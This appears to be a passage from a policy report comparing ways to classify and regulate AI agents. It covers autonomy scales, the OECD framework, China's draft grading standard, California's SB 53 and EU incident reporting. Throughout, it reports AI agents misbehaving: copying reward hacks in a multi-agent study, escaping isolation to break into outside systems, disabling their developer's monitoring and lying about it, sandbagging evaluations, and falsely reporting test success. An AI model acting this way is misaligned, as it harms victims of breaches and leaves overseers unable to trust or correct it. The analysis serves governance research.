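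Better design can help. IMDA recommends short, clear requests instead of long logs, because people who get too many alerts stop reading them and tend to trust a system that has worked well before. But if the agent writes the request, the reviewer depends on the agent's description of its own action. Software outside the agent could show the exact command and the files it would affect, which would make a false or careless description easier to notice.

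Feng and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. They add that a level 4 agent may be about as risky as a level 5 agent if the user can enable an action with one simple approval. The current version of IMDA's framework suggests monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who approves 200 requests in a row, each within two seconds, is probably not reading them.

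### Cheating that spreads between agents

The scales so far grade one agent at a time. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, published in November, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when agents can see one another's work. The study reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests of their code was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code that passed the faulty test.

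When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected.

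Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one agent planted in each network always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced the spread. Three rounds after the first cheat, 12% of agents were cheating in networks with warnings and 30% in networks without them.

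An agent could have the same model, instructions and level of autonomy whether or not it cheated, so grading agents one by one would not show which ones cheated. Feng and colleagues' scale has a related gap because it allows an agent's "user" to be another AI. Every agent in a group could be rated at a low level of autonomy because another agent approves its actions, even though no person supervises any of them.

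The results have important limits. In most of the experiments, the researcher planted the first cheat, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The network experiments used a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. The habit also didn't always last, since all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule when they moved to a second problem.

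The experiments are therefore good evidence that cheating can spread, but they don't establish how often it does in ordinary workplaces. They are a strong reason to test agents in the groups they will work in. IMDA already warns that several agents together can behave in ways nobody could predict from testing each one alone.

### Whether autonomy is a scale at all

Mohanty, who was the lead writer of India's AI Governance Guidelines, replaces the single scale with five features:

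| Feature | What a regulator has to consider |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | How much human oversight the agent needs |
| Tool use | Which data and systems it can reach |
| Multi-step action | How errors build up, especially irreversible ones |
| Influence | How much it changes its digital or physical surroundings |
| Adaptability | Whether its behaviour drifts as it gains memory and experience |

The list includes permissions and task length, the two factors that a level of autonomy hides. But it has no cut-offs, and Mohanty based it partly on interviews with experts who disagreed. One researcher considered influence the main source of risk. On adaptability, one practitioner said people still define the goals, while another said agents already set their own. The features make a useful checklist for an assessor, but they do not yet sort agents into classes.

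Osmond and Jego make the more basic objection that autonomy comes from a change in the software's structure and is not a matter of degree. An ordinary chatbot's model produces an answer and stops, while the program around an agent keeps running the model's commands and returning the results until some condition ends the loop. On this view, regulators who talk about levels pay too much attention to whether a person is present and should instead examine the developer's choices about which commands the program can run and which systems it can reach.

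The threshold in the objection is real, since a model without tools can't act. The objection also shows why it is dangerous to define agents by level. A law that covered only levels 4 and 5 would miss a level 3 agent that already plans its work and uses tools. A yes-or-no test for the loop and its tools would be a better way to decide which systems the law covers.

But agents that pass this test can still differ greatly. With the same loop, one may pause before each command and another may run 500 commands overnight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without grades, regulators risk applying identical standards to very different agents, burdening some too much and supervising others too little. They suggest occasional reviews for an agent limited to a single automated task, and continuous monitoring with a way to override the agent when it works largely alone. Those recommendations don't require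 a precise measure of autonomy, since even with three broad levels a company would know whether it needs someone on call at night.

### The test agent under two settings

Suppose the test agent has full access to a customer's servers and can rent computing power. Under the setting "ask each time", the customer must approve every command and rental. Under "run unattended", the agent needs no approval, but the customer can read its logs and stop it.

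| Scale | Ask each time | Run unattended |
|---|---|---|
| OECD and EU definitions | An AI system; its autonomy triggers no duties | The same |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 1 or 2, because the customer approves each action but the agent does much of the planning | Level 5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy only | 2 out of 5 | 4 out of 5 |
| IMDA | Lowest level of autonomy, large action-space | Highest level of autonomy, large action-space |
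| Shanghai draft | L3, if it passes the tests for that grade | The same |

The customer can move from the first setting to the second with one click. Requiring approval for each rental is a real obstacle to self-proliferation, because a person would have to agree to pay for the computer a copy would run on. Approval gives less protection against the deletion of a backup, since the agent's request might not mention that the files include one. Neither setting makes the agent's reports more truthful.

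Restricting the agent's permissions could reduce the danger more than lowering its level of autonomy. If the customer let the agent run unattended on a disposable copy of the customer's servers, without internet access or a way to pay for anything, the agent would still be at level 5. But it could not delete the real backup or rent a computer unless it first escaped from that environment.

While only employees use the agent, the developer controls its approvals and permissions. Once the developer sells access online, it can still limit the settings customers may choose. The published weights have no level of autonomy, because whoever downloads them supplies the program that runs the commands and can leave out the approvals.

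## Schemes that combine several criteria

Some governments and standards bodies use several criteria at once because each criterion describes only part of a system. For example, a customer can change the test agent's level of autonomy with one click, and its developer can change its class under EU law by rewriting the manual, but neither step changes the amount of compute used to train its model.

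Schemes combine criteria in two main ways. The OECD's scheme describes a system on several dimensions and leaves the user to decide what the description means. A Chinese draft standard of July 2026 instead grades each risk and gives the system the strictest of those grades. A description keeps more detail, but a single grade is easier to link to legal duties.

### The OECD's five dimensions

The OECD published its Framework for the Classification of AI Systems in February 2022. In an earlier consultation draft, the OECD gave its purpose as helping policymakers, regulators and legislators assess the opportunities and risks of different types of AI system. The final version has five dimensions:

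| Dimension | What an assessor records | Entry for the test agent |
|---|---|---|
| People and planet | Who uses the system, whom it affects, and what it could do to rights, well-being and the environment | Programmers use it; it can affect anyone whose data is on the same computers |
| Economic context | Sector, business function, scale of use, and whether the activity is critical | Depends on the customer |
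| Data and input | Where data comes from, how people or sensors collect it, and its structure | Written instructions, code and the results of commands |
| AI model | The type of model and how it acquires its abilities | A neural network that learned from data and from practice on tasks |
| Task and output | What the system does and how far it acts without a person | Pursues a goal; high autonomy when it runs unattended |

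A scheme with several dimensions can distinguish systems that look alike on one of them. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken 2021), a CSET report, gives the example of the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero and a missile defence system. Both are highly autonomous, but only the missile defence system could harm people by making a mistake.

The framework has no weights, cut-offs or overall grade and imposes no duties, so its users must draw their own conclusions. Two regulators could fill in the table identically, and one could require a licence for the agent while the other did nothing. This is reasonable for an organisation whose members have different laws, but a company cannot work out what to do from the framework alone.

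The OECD also found that the framework suits specific applications better than general systems. The test agent fits poorly because its economic context changes with every customer. If a hospital and a games studio both buy the agent, describing it accurately takes two profiles.

### How consistently people apply the dimensions

A description is useful only if different people would describe the same system in the same way. Aiken tested this with 361 people in the United States who had at least finished high school, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person used one of four frameworks to classify several AI systems from short descriptions, such as those of a credit-scoring tool and software that finds icebergs in satellite images. They produced 1,831 classifications in total.

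Three of the frameworks, developed with the US Department of Homeland Security, had only two dimensions, autonomy and impact. The fourth had nine items from an early version of the OECD framework. Aiken called an answer consistent if at least 65% of people chose it, and accurate if at least 65% chose the same answer as experts.

With the OECD items, people agreed on 51% of the answers. They did fairly well on a system's tasks and context, including its intended users and its effect on individuals, but badly on the more technical items. AlphaGo Zero was the only system for which enough people correctly identified how the model had acquired its capabilities. For three of the seven systems, their answers about data structure were no better than random guesses.

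Autonomy was the worst item. People agreed on it for only one of the seven systems, a tool that predicts drug interactions, and their answer differed from the experts'.

This reversed an early finding. Preliminary notes for the OECD (2021), covering 114 classifications by 38 people, had listed autonomy among the items people judged well, because a majority got it right for all but two systems. The final study had more answers and a stricter standard than a simple majority. The stricter standard doesn't explain the whole difference, because people agreed on the autonomy of only three of the seven systems even when Aiken lowered the threshold to just over half.

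Clearer labels helped a little. One of the two-dimension frameworks replaced "high", "medium" and "low" autonomy with "action", "decision" and "perception", named for the last step the system completes without a person. It did best of the three frameworks, but people still agreed on autonomy for only two of eight systems, compared with five of eight for impact.

The OECD framework's length was also a problem. According to the OECD notes, 48% of the people who left the preliminary survey unfinished gave up on the OECD framework, compared with 10% on the shorter ones. The notes also raise the question of how an assessor can tell where a system starts and ends. This is harder to answer for agents than for iceberg detectors, because an agent that can rent another computer has no fixed boundary.

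These results are weaker evidence about professional regulators, because most participants were not experts, they worked from a paragraph of text, and the systems were simple by today's standards. Aiken also tried the two-dimension frameworks on 11 US officials, who agreed on 57% of the impact ratings and 29% of the autonomy ratings. That sample is tiny, but the pattern is the same. Aiken attributes part of the difficulty to missing information, since the public rarely has the technical details. Developers have those details, which is a reason both to let them classify their own systems and to check their answers.

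### From Framework 2.0 to China's draft standard

China's route to a combined grade began with the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a document without legal force that the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 released on 15 September 2025. The first version, released a year earlier, had only raised the idea of grading AI systems. According to SESEC, version 2.0 grades risks by where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. Together, these factors give one of five levels, from low to extremely serious.

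*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the grading system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic" and notes that it leaves sector regulators to adapt it to their own fields. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal grading standard.

TC260 published the draft of that standard on 15 July 2026. China Briefing, which a consultancy for foreign investors publishes, describes two stages. In the first, the developer or operator of an AI application classifies it by three criteria:

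- the scenario, such as finance, healthcare or education;
- the task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously;
- the application's intelligence, meaning its capability and autonomy.

In the second stage, the assessor considers how likely and how severe each risk is, and gives the application one of five levels: low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major. The highest applicable level decides the overall grade. An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition (together with wider social effects) and ethics.

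The draft replaces scale of use, one of Framework 2.0's factors, with the task, though scale can still affect severity. This is an improvement for agents, because the harm they can do depends little on how many customers use them.

The draft may still change. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *China* both give 13 September 2027 as the deadline for comments, and China Briefing infers from the unusually long period that the committee expects many comments. But the year could be a misprint, since 13 September 2026 was exactly 60 days after publication.

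TC260 has meanwhile updated the parent document to version 3.0, released on 14 September according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a report by China's state news agency. The new version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), again gives scenario, intelligence and scale as examples of grading factors, and adds an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

Version 3.0 is also unusually direct about the three risks. It warns that a model pursuing a goal may obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators or hide its real abilities. One passage describes models that escaped isolation and broke into real external systems to improve their test scores. The passage names no company, but it fits the Hugging Face breach.

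### The test agent's grade

Suppose a software company in China buys the test agent through its online interface and lets it run unattended. The scenario is ordinary software development. The task is harder to classify, because writing code is content generation but running commands on a live server is closer to autonomous control. The agent's capability and autonomy are high.

The next step is to list what could go wrong and rate each risk. The ratings below and the resulting levels are illustrative judgements, not TC260's, and another assessor could justify different ones.

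| Risk | Domain | Probability | Severity | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks into another organisation's computers | Cyber systems | Low | Very high | Major |
| Deletes the customer's only backup | Cyber systems | Moderate | High | Relatively serious |
| Runs copies of itself elsewhere | Cyber systems | Very low while the weights stay on the developer's servers | Very high | Relatively serious |
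| Exposes the customer's private code | Information | Low | Moderate | General |
| Falsely reports that a test succeeded | Cognition | High | Usually low | General |
| Writes software that treats some groups unfairly | Ethics | Low | Moderate | General |
| Damages machinery | Physical world | Very low, with no machines connected | High | Low |

The strictest level is "major", so that is the agent's grade.

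If the customer required approval for every command, the break-in would become less likely and might fall to "relatively serious", which would lower the overall grade. If the customer were a hospital, deleting a backup could endanger patients and might also be rated "major", in which case reducing the risk of a break-in would no longer be enough to lower the grade.

The agent could receive a grade even when only the developer's employees use it, because China Briefing describes the draft as covering developers and operators of AI applications. China's 2023 measures on generative AI, by contrast, apply only to services offered to the public. After the developer publishes the weights, each person who adds tools to them creates a separate application to grade. Self-proliferation would then be much more likely, and grading it "extraordinarily major" would be defensible.

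### What the strictest-result rule changes

If g₁ to gₙ are the levels of the individual risks, the rule is

overall grade = max(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)

If "low" counts as 1 and "extraordinarily major" as 5, the test agent's seven levels are 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1. Their maximum is 4, but their average is about 2.4. If the grade were the average, the developer could lower it by adding risks rated "low" to the list, without making the agent any less likely to break into someone's computer.

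Canada's government scores systems with a questionnaire and converts the total into an impact level. Adding points accounts for moderate problems that can be serious together, which using only the highest score would miss, but it also lets good answers on one subject offset a dangerous answer on another. South Korea's safety rules apply only when a system meets all their conditions, which keeps the number of regulated systems small. This is nearly the opposite of the strictest-result rule, under which meeting one condition is enough.

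The strictest-result rule closes some of the gaps that single criteria leave. The EU's list of high-risk purposes doesn't include software development, but the Chinese task criterion can distinguish an agent that controls a live server from a program that suggests lines of code. A small model distilled from a large one may fall below every compute threshold and still rate highly for intelligence. Kiro caused Amazon's outage while maintaining a tool for tracking cloud spending, a scenario that would have looked mild even though the task would not have.

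The rule also makes every mistake upwards count. Suppose an assessor has a 10% chance of rating each of seven risks too high, the errors are independent, and any one of them would be large enough to raise the overall grade. The chance that the final grade is too high is then

1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 52%

That example is pessimistic, since many errors would affect risks far below the maximum. But Aiken's results suggest that ratings of autonomy, which is part of the intelligence criterion, may be less reliable than in the example. A regulator that attaches expensive duties to the upper levels should expect companies to dispute the ratings, sometimes correctly.

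### Blind spots that the criteria share

Adding criteria helps a scheme catch more dangerous systems only if the criteria fail for different reasons. If three criteria each miss 20% of dangerous agents, and their failures are independent, all three together miss only 0.8% of them (0.2^3). But if all three rely on the developer's description, and one developer in ten leaves out that its agent can rent computers, the scheme will misjudge those developers' agents, and adding more criteria that rely on the same description won't help.

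The Chinese draft has this weakness because developers or operators grade their own systems. A company that calls the test agent a "code-writing assistant" could classify its task as content generation, its scenario as office work and its autonomy as moderate. Each answer is only slightly wrong, but together they could produce a much lower grade. China Briefing advises companies to learn the grading logic early so they can design products and human oversight around a target level. This improves safety if a company adds real approval steps to reach that level, but not if it only changes the description.

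An honest description of a system can also be wrong. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI regarded the agents' test environment as isolated from the internet. An assessor who accepted this would have recorded a closed research scenario and a very low probability of harm to outsiders. The agents would have rated highly on capability, but the overall grade could still have been low, because every estimate of harm depended on the environment being isolated.

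Outside checks are the obvious remedy, and China's approach includes them, but the testing they need is incomplete. According to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told state media that China combines companies' self-assessment with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. The article also quotes Wang Zhiwei, of a technical centre under China's internet regulator, as saying that routine professional testing still needs to be put in place to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safeguards.

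Outside testers and the developer may also get the same misleading score from a model that deliberately underperforms in tests, a problem that TC260 notes in Framework 3.0. Their agreement would then seem to confirm the score.

The draft has an advantage over classification by capability alone, because an estimate of probability has to include propensity. But a company could rate the probability of a rare behaviour as "low" just because it has never seen a break-in. A cautious rule would base the grade on severity when the evidence on probability is poor.

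### Reassessment and its cost

If an assessor applies the criteria only once, before launch, later changes can also make the grade outdated on all of them. The developer might give the agent a payment card, a newer model and access to a hospital's records, which would change its task, intelligence and scenario.

According to China Briefing, the draft makes grading a continuing process through "dynamic reassessment". Companies would need to keep records of their grades and decide in advance which changes require a new grade. Li similarly said of Framework 3.0 that testers should change what they test, and in which scenarios, as the technology develops.

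The strictest-result rule makes reassessment somewhat less work. After a change, the assessor has to re-rate only the risks it affects, then take the highest level across all seven risks. Connecting the test agent to a payment card would require new ratings for self-proliferation and break-ins, but probably not for unfair software. A new underlying model could affect all seven.

In China, intermediaries reportedly charge 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to prepare one generative AI filing. If a reassessment cost the same and the agent changed significantly every month, the developer would pay 180,000 to 960,000 yuan a year. A large developer could easily afford that, but a start-up with ten employees would have a good reason to delay updates or call them minor. The cost could be much lower if the company reused most of its previous assessment.

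Scheduled reassessments cannot keep up with settings that customers change themselves. Software could instead recalculate part of the grade whenever a user changes a permission, and block the change if it would raise the grade above a set level. This would work for settings that the developer controls, but not for published weights.

### What a grade would trigger

The draft would not create legal duties by itself. National standards like it are usually voluntary, although China Briefing says regulators often use them to judge whether companies have complied with binding laws. State-owned companies may also ask for a grade in their tenders before any law requires one. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), legal scholar Wen Yuheng similarly describes Framework 3.0 as a voluntary guide that regulators can use as a yardstick.

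Chinese scholars have proposed stronger consequences in two draft laws of their own. A group led by Zhang Linghan, of the China University of Political Science and Law, published one in March 2024. Its "critical AI" category would impose extra safety duties. A system would qualify if it is part of critical infrastructure, strongly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity, or is a foundation model above a certain level of computing power, parameters or use. Any one ground is enough, so the category works much like the strictest-result rule with only two grades.

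Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote the other proposal, the Model Law, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) labels an "unofficial scholars' draft". A national AI authority would keep a list of products and services that need a permit, chosen for their importance and the harm they could do. Developers of anything not on the list would only have to register it. The permit would cover research and development as well as supply, so a company could need one even for an agent it never releases.

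The test agent might be critical AI under the 2024 draft, depending on where the government set the level for foundation models. Under the Model Law, it would need a permit only if the authority had put such agents on the list. A list is easier to update than a statute, but like the EU's list of high-risk uses, it covers only dangers that officials have already recognised.

Neither proposal is law, so a company that grades its agent "major" takes on no new legal duties by doing so until a binding rule refers to the five levels. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. In its 2025 plan, it no longer named such a bill but still promised to advance legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. China Briefing interprets this as dropping a comprehensive law in favour of pilots, standards and narrower rules, while others emphasise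 that legislative work continues. The plan is compatible with both interpretations, since it dropped the specific bill without ruling out a later one.

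## Duties triggered by the developer's size or by events

Every scheme discussed so far depends on someone describing an AI system correctly before it causes harm. Lawmakers can rely less on that description by regulating the developer as an organisation, as banking law does with banks, or by setting duties triggered by an event, such as an agent disabling its developer's monitoring. California law includes some duties of both kinds, and EU law has a duty triggered by incidents involving the most capable models. Most other ideas of this kind are still proposals.

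### The case for regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares drug regulation with bank regulation. A drug company usually can't make a pill riskier after shipping it, so approving each drug makes sense. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. AI developers are more like banks, because the safety of their products depends on monitoring and security that the company has to keep up every day.

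Some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if a skilled agent that lacks dangerous biological data is paired with a much weaker model that has it.

Regulating the company also avoids having to decide when a model is new. Developers constantly retrain, combine and add tools to existing models, and a law requiring a report on every change would be unworkable. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous propensities in the models it is training, storing or supplying. It would also report major risky decisions in between. The regular reports could cover internal models without anyone having to decide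 whether the company had "supplied" them.

Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier. They do not settle on specific duties, which could range from publishing information to undergoing inspections as strict as those at nuclear plants.

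A company might try to avoid size-based duties by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. But banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and regulators would have so few firms to watch that evasion would be fairly obvious.

### California's revenue test

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies its size test only to companies that meet its compute threshold. A company that trains, or starts training, a model above that threshold is a "frontier developer". It is a "large" one if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

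| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish a short report with each new frontier model | All frontier developers |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers |
| Not retaliate against safety staff who disclose serious dangers | All frontier developers |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments about internal use | Large frontier developers |

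The duties on internal use cover much of what supply-based rules miss. In its framework, a large developer must explain how it secures unreleased weights and how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The summaries are confidential and due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

But a risk is "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. An agent that reads files on a government health website is far below that threshold. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties only from large developers, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest of them.

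Revenue is also an odd measure for a company that uses its best model only internally. A laboratory that spends $2 billion of investors' money a year and has no customers would be covered under Ball and Ramakrishnan's test but not under California's. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* gives example thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. A law that applied to companies that met either threshold would cover this laboratory as well as a company with large sales and modest research costs.

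### Small developers, published weights and incumbents

A small company can build a capable agent. At the earlier assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, training the test agent's model costs about $56 million. A company could train it 17 times in a year for less than $1 billion.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate those models, though they would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. The California Legislature similarly acknowledged in its law that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

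Published weights make the problem worse. The short retraining described earlier, which could teach the test agent's model to ignore its safeguards, would cost about $250 at the same chip price. A spending threshold low enough to cover the person who does this would also cover nearly everyone who uses a computer for work.

A size test exempts start-ups, which answers the common complaint that the fixed costs of complying with AI regulation favour established companies. But established companies may still benefit if they write the rules. A Lawfare article discusses a self-regulatory organisation for AI, which the US executive branch is considering. All frontier developers would have to follow its rules, and companies could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics expect the industry to capture such a body. In response, the article recommends designing its governance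 and supervision carefully. That could help, but the agency would need its own experts to challenge companies that employ most of the specialists.

### Critical safety incidents in California

Incident rules need no forecast of which systems will be dangerous. In California, every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The California Legislature defined four kinds of incident:

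- theft of, tampering with or other unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, if someone dies or is injured as a result;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, for example an unsupervised cyberattack that does over $1 billion in damage;
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to undermine the company's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to elicit such behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

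Only the fourth can apply before anyone suffers harm. It explicitly covers deceptive behaviour, but only towards the developer. An agent that falsely tells a customer it ran a test is outside the definition, however often it does so.

Self-proliferation is not reportable in itself. An agent could copy its weights to a rented server and run there for a month, and the company would have to report it only if someone was hurt or the agent deceived the company in a way that met the fourth definition.

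Few of the 2026 incidents would clearly qualify even if all the models involved had exceeded the compute threshold. The Medicare breach injured nobody and did little damage. The Hugging Face case comes closer, because in one attack on OpenAI's own systems the agents stored their content under the name of a trusted file. OpenAI could reply that this happened during a hacking test, but the test was meant to elicit attacks on practice targets, not on OpenAI.

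The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring in the cases it described in October fit the definition even more closely. One of them falsely denied what it had done, but the definition requires deception used to subvert the monitoring, and a lie told afterwards may not count. OpenAI would also have to conclude that the episode showed materially increased catastrophic risk, which gives it considerable room to decide not to report.

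### The EU's duty to report serious incidents

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk, whatever their revenue, to track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act sets no minimum number of victims or billion-dollar damage threshold, so it can cover smaller harms than California's law.

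The voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines for a first report, which run from when the provider learns that its model was involved:

| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

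The second row comes much closer to covering self-proliferation than anything in California's definition, because it applies to theft of the weights even if no copy has hurt anyone yet. Ordinary false reports fall outside the duty unless they lead to one of the listed harms.

### Discovery and honest reporting

Incident-reporting duties begin after something has gone wrong. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* supports them on the grounds that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm, and that reports can show regulators where their existing powers apply or fall short. Reporting works well for failures that recur on a small scale, but it is much less useful if the first serious case is an agent that runs on stolen weights and that nobody can find.

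A reporting deadline also can't make a company notice an incident sooner. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least 29 more to tell the Australian government. A 15-day deadline would have cut the second delay by at least two weeks but would not have shortened the first.

A company that monitors its agents less will discover fewer incidents and owe fewer reports. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly object that laws triggered by a model's dangerous properties could give developers a reason not to look for those properties. A duty to report incidents therefore works best alongside a duty to monitor agents.

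*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, criticizes the law for having no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law lets members of the public report incidents, which could help when the victim notices first, as Hugging Face did. But a victim may not know which company's model was responsible.

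Outsiders can't yet judge how well California's system works, because individual incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. By 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The legislature would have to make any change.

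### Measuring companies and checking use

Some proposals would replace occasional reports with continuous measurement. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that with intermittent oversight, regulators lack the tools to supervise agents and intervene when necessary.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public metrics: how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. In September, Wheatley (2026) reported on them in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. The metrics describe a company's activity rather than a product, so they can cover models the company never sells.

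The oversight metric is the most relevant to the three risks, but its value depends on what the company counts. OpenAI's unheeded June alarm would have counted as a success if the metric included every alarm, but not if it included only alarms that led someone to stop an agent.

Anthropic has published a snapshot of its own figures. It also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who would check its safety practices, monitor the metrics and report incidents. These steps are voluntary, and a company with worse figures could decline to publish them.

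Other duties could apply each time someone runs a model. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari reviews 20 mechanisms for monitoring use, verifying what is running and enforcing limits. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already uses the underlying commercial technology, but regulators may not yet be able to rely on them. For example, many cloud companies know who pays for their services, but a payment check may not reveal who controls an agent.

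The ratings assume a cooperative company and users of low to medium skill. None of the 20 mechanisms is adequate against a company that runs a model, has a state's resources and wants to evade control. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside the model, though controls on the surrounding platform may remain. The ratings also depend partly on judgement. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed exactly on five and was more cautious about the other two.

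A threshold for inference compute shows the practical difficulty. Suppose a law required extra checks on any customer who used more than 10^21 FLOP in a day. For the test agent, which needs about 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, that is

10^21 / (6 × 10^11) ≈ 1.7 billion tokens

A customer could avoid the checks by splitting the work among ten accounts, and an agent might break into a server using too few tokens to trigger them. Monitoring each request more closely would catch more, but it would reveal much more about users' private affairs than monitoring a training run does.

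### Evaluators and liability, or approval before release

US Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bipartisan SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties for violations, and create emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

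A discussion draft followed within about two weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two rival bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. None of the three is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

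The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The MONITOR Act would instead require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Approval can keep a bad model away from customers, but it relies mostly on tests and doesn't cover models that a company never releases. Evaluators inside the company could see unreleased models in use.

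Liability also suits the 2026 breaches because their victims were not the agents' users. It would give developers a reason to prevent harms that no regulator had thought to list. But victims have to identify the developer and prove what happened, and compensation can't undo self-proliferation. Most of the draft's measures also wouldn't start for 18 months.

### The test agent at a large and a small company

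Suppose the test agent belongs to a company with $3 billion in revenue that spends $2 billion a year on AI research. Then suppose a company with 40 employees, $20 million in revenue and $80 million in research spending built an identical agent.

| Rule | Status | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | No duties for this agent, because its model is below the compute threshold | The same |
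| EU serious-incident duty | Law | Applies once the model is on the EU market | The same |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule | Proposal | Covers the company, including its internal use of the agent | Does not apply |
| Anthropic's example size thresholds | Proposal | Meets both | Meets neither |

The result for the large company under California law would be the same even if it had also trained a bigger model that counts as a frontier model. The company would then be a large frontier developer, but its framework, internal-use summaries and incident reports would concern the bigger model. If the small company's model had been above the compute threshold, the small company would have had to report incidents but would have faced no civil penalty for failing to do so.

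Suppose the agent copies its weights to a rented server while customers are using it online. Under the EU's Code, either company would have five days to make a first report if the breach was serious. If the agent deletes a customer's only backup, the EU reporting duty applies only if the loss amounts to serious harm to property or another listed harm. If the agent produces a false message that a software test succeeded, but nothing breaks, neither company has an incident to report.

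Liability under a law like the SAFE AI draft could create a bigger difference between the two companies, if it covered both. The large one could pay for a $100 million break-in out of its revenue, but the small one would probably go bankrupt and leave the victim with little. Compulsory insurance could reduce that difference, and the insurer would have its own reason to ask how the agent is monitored.

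Once either company publishes the weights, people can run copies of the agent on their own computers, where the company can't see the logs. If one of those copies breaks into a hospital's computer systems, the developer's duty to report begins only when it learns that its model was involved.
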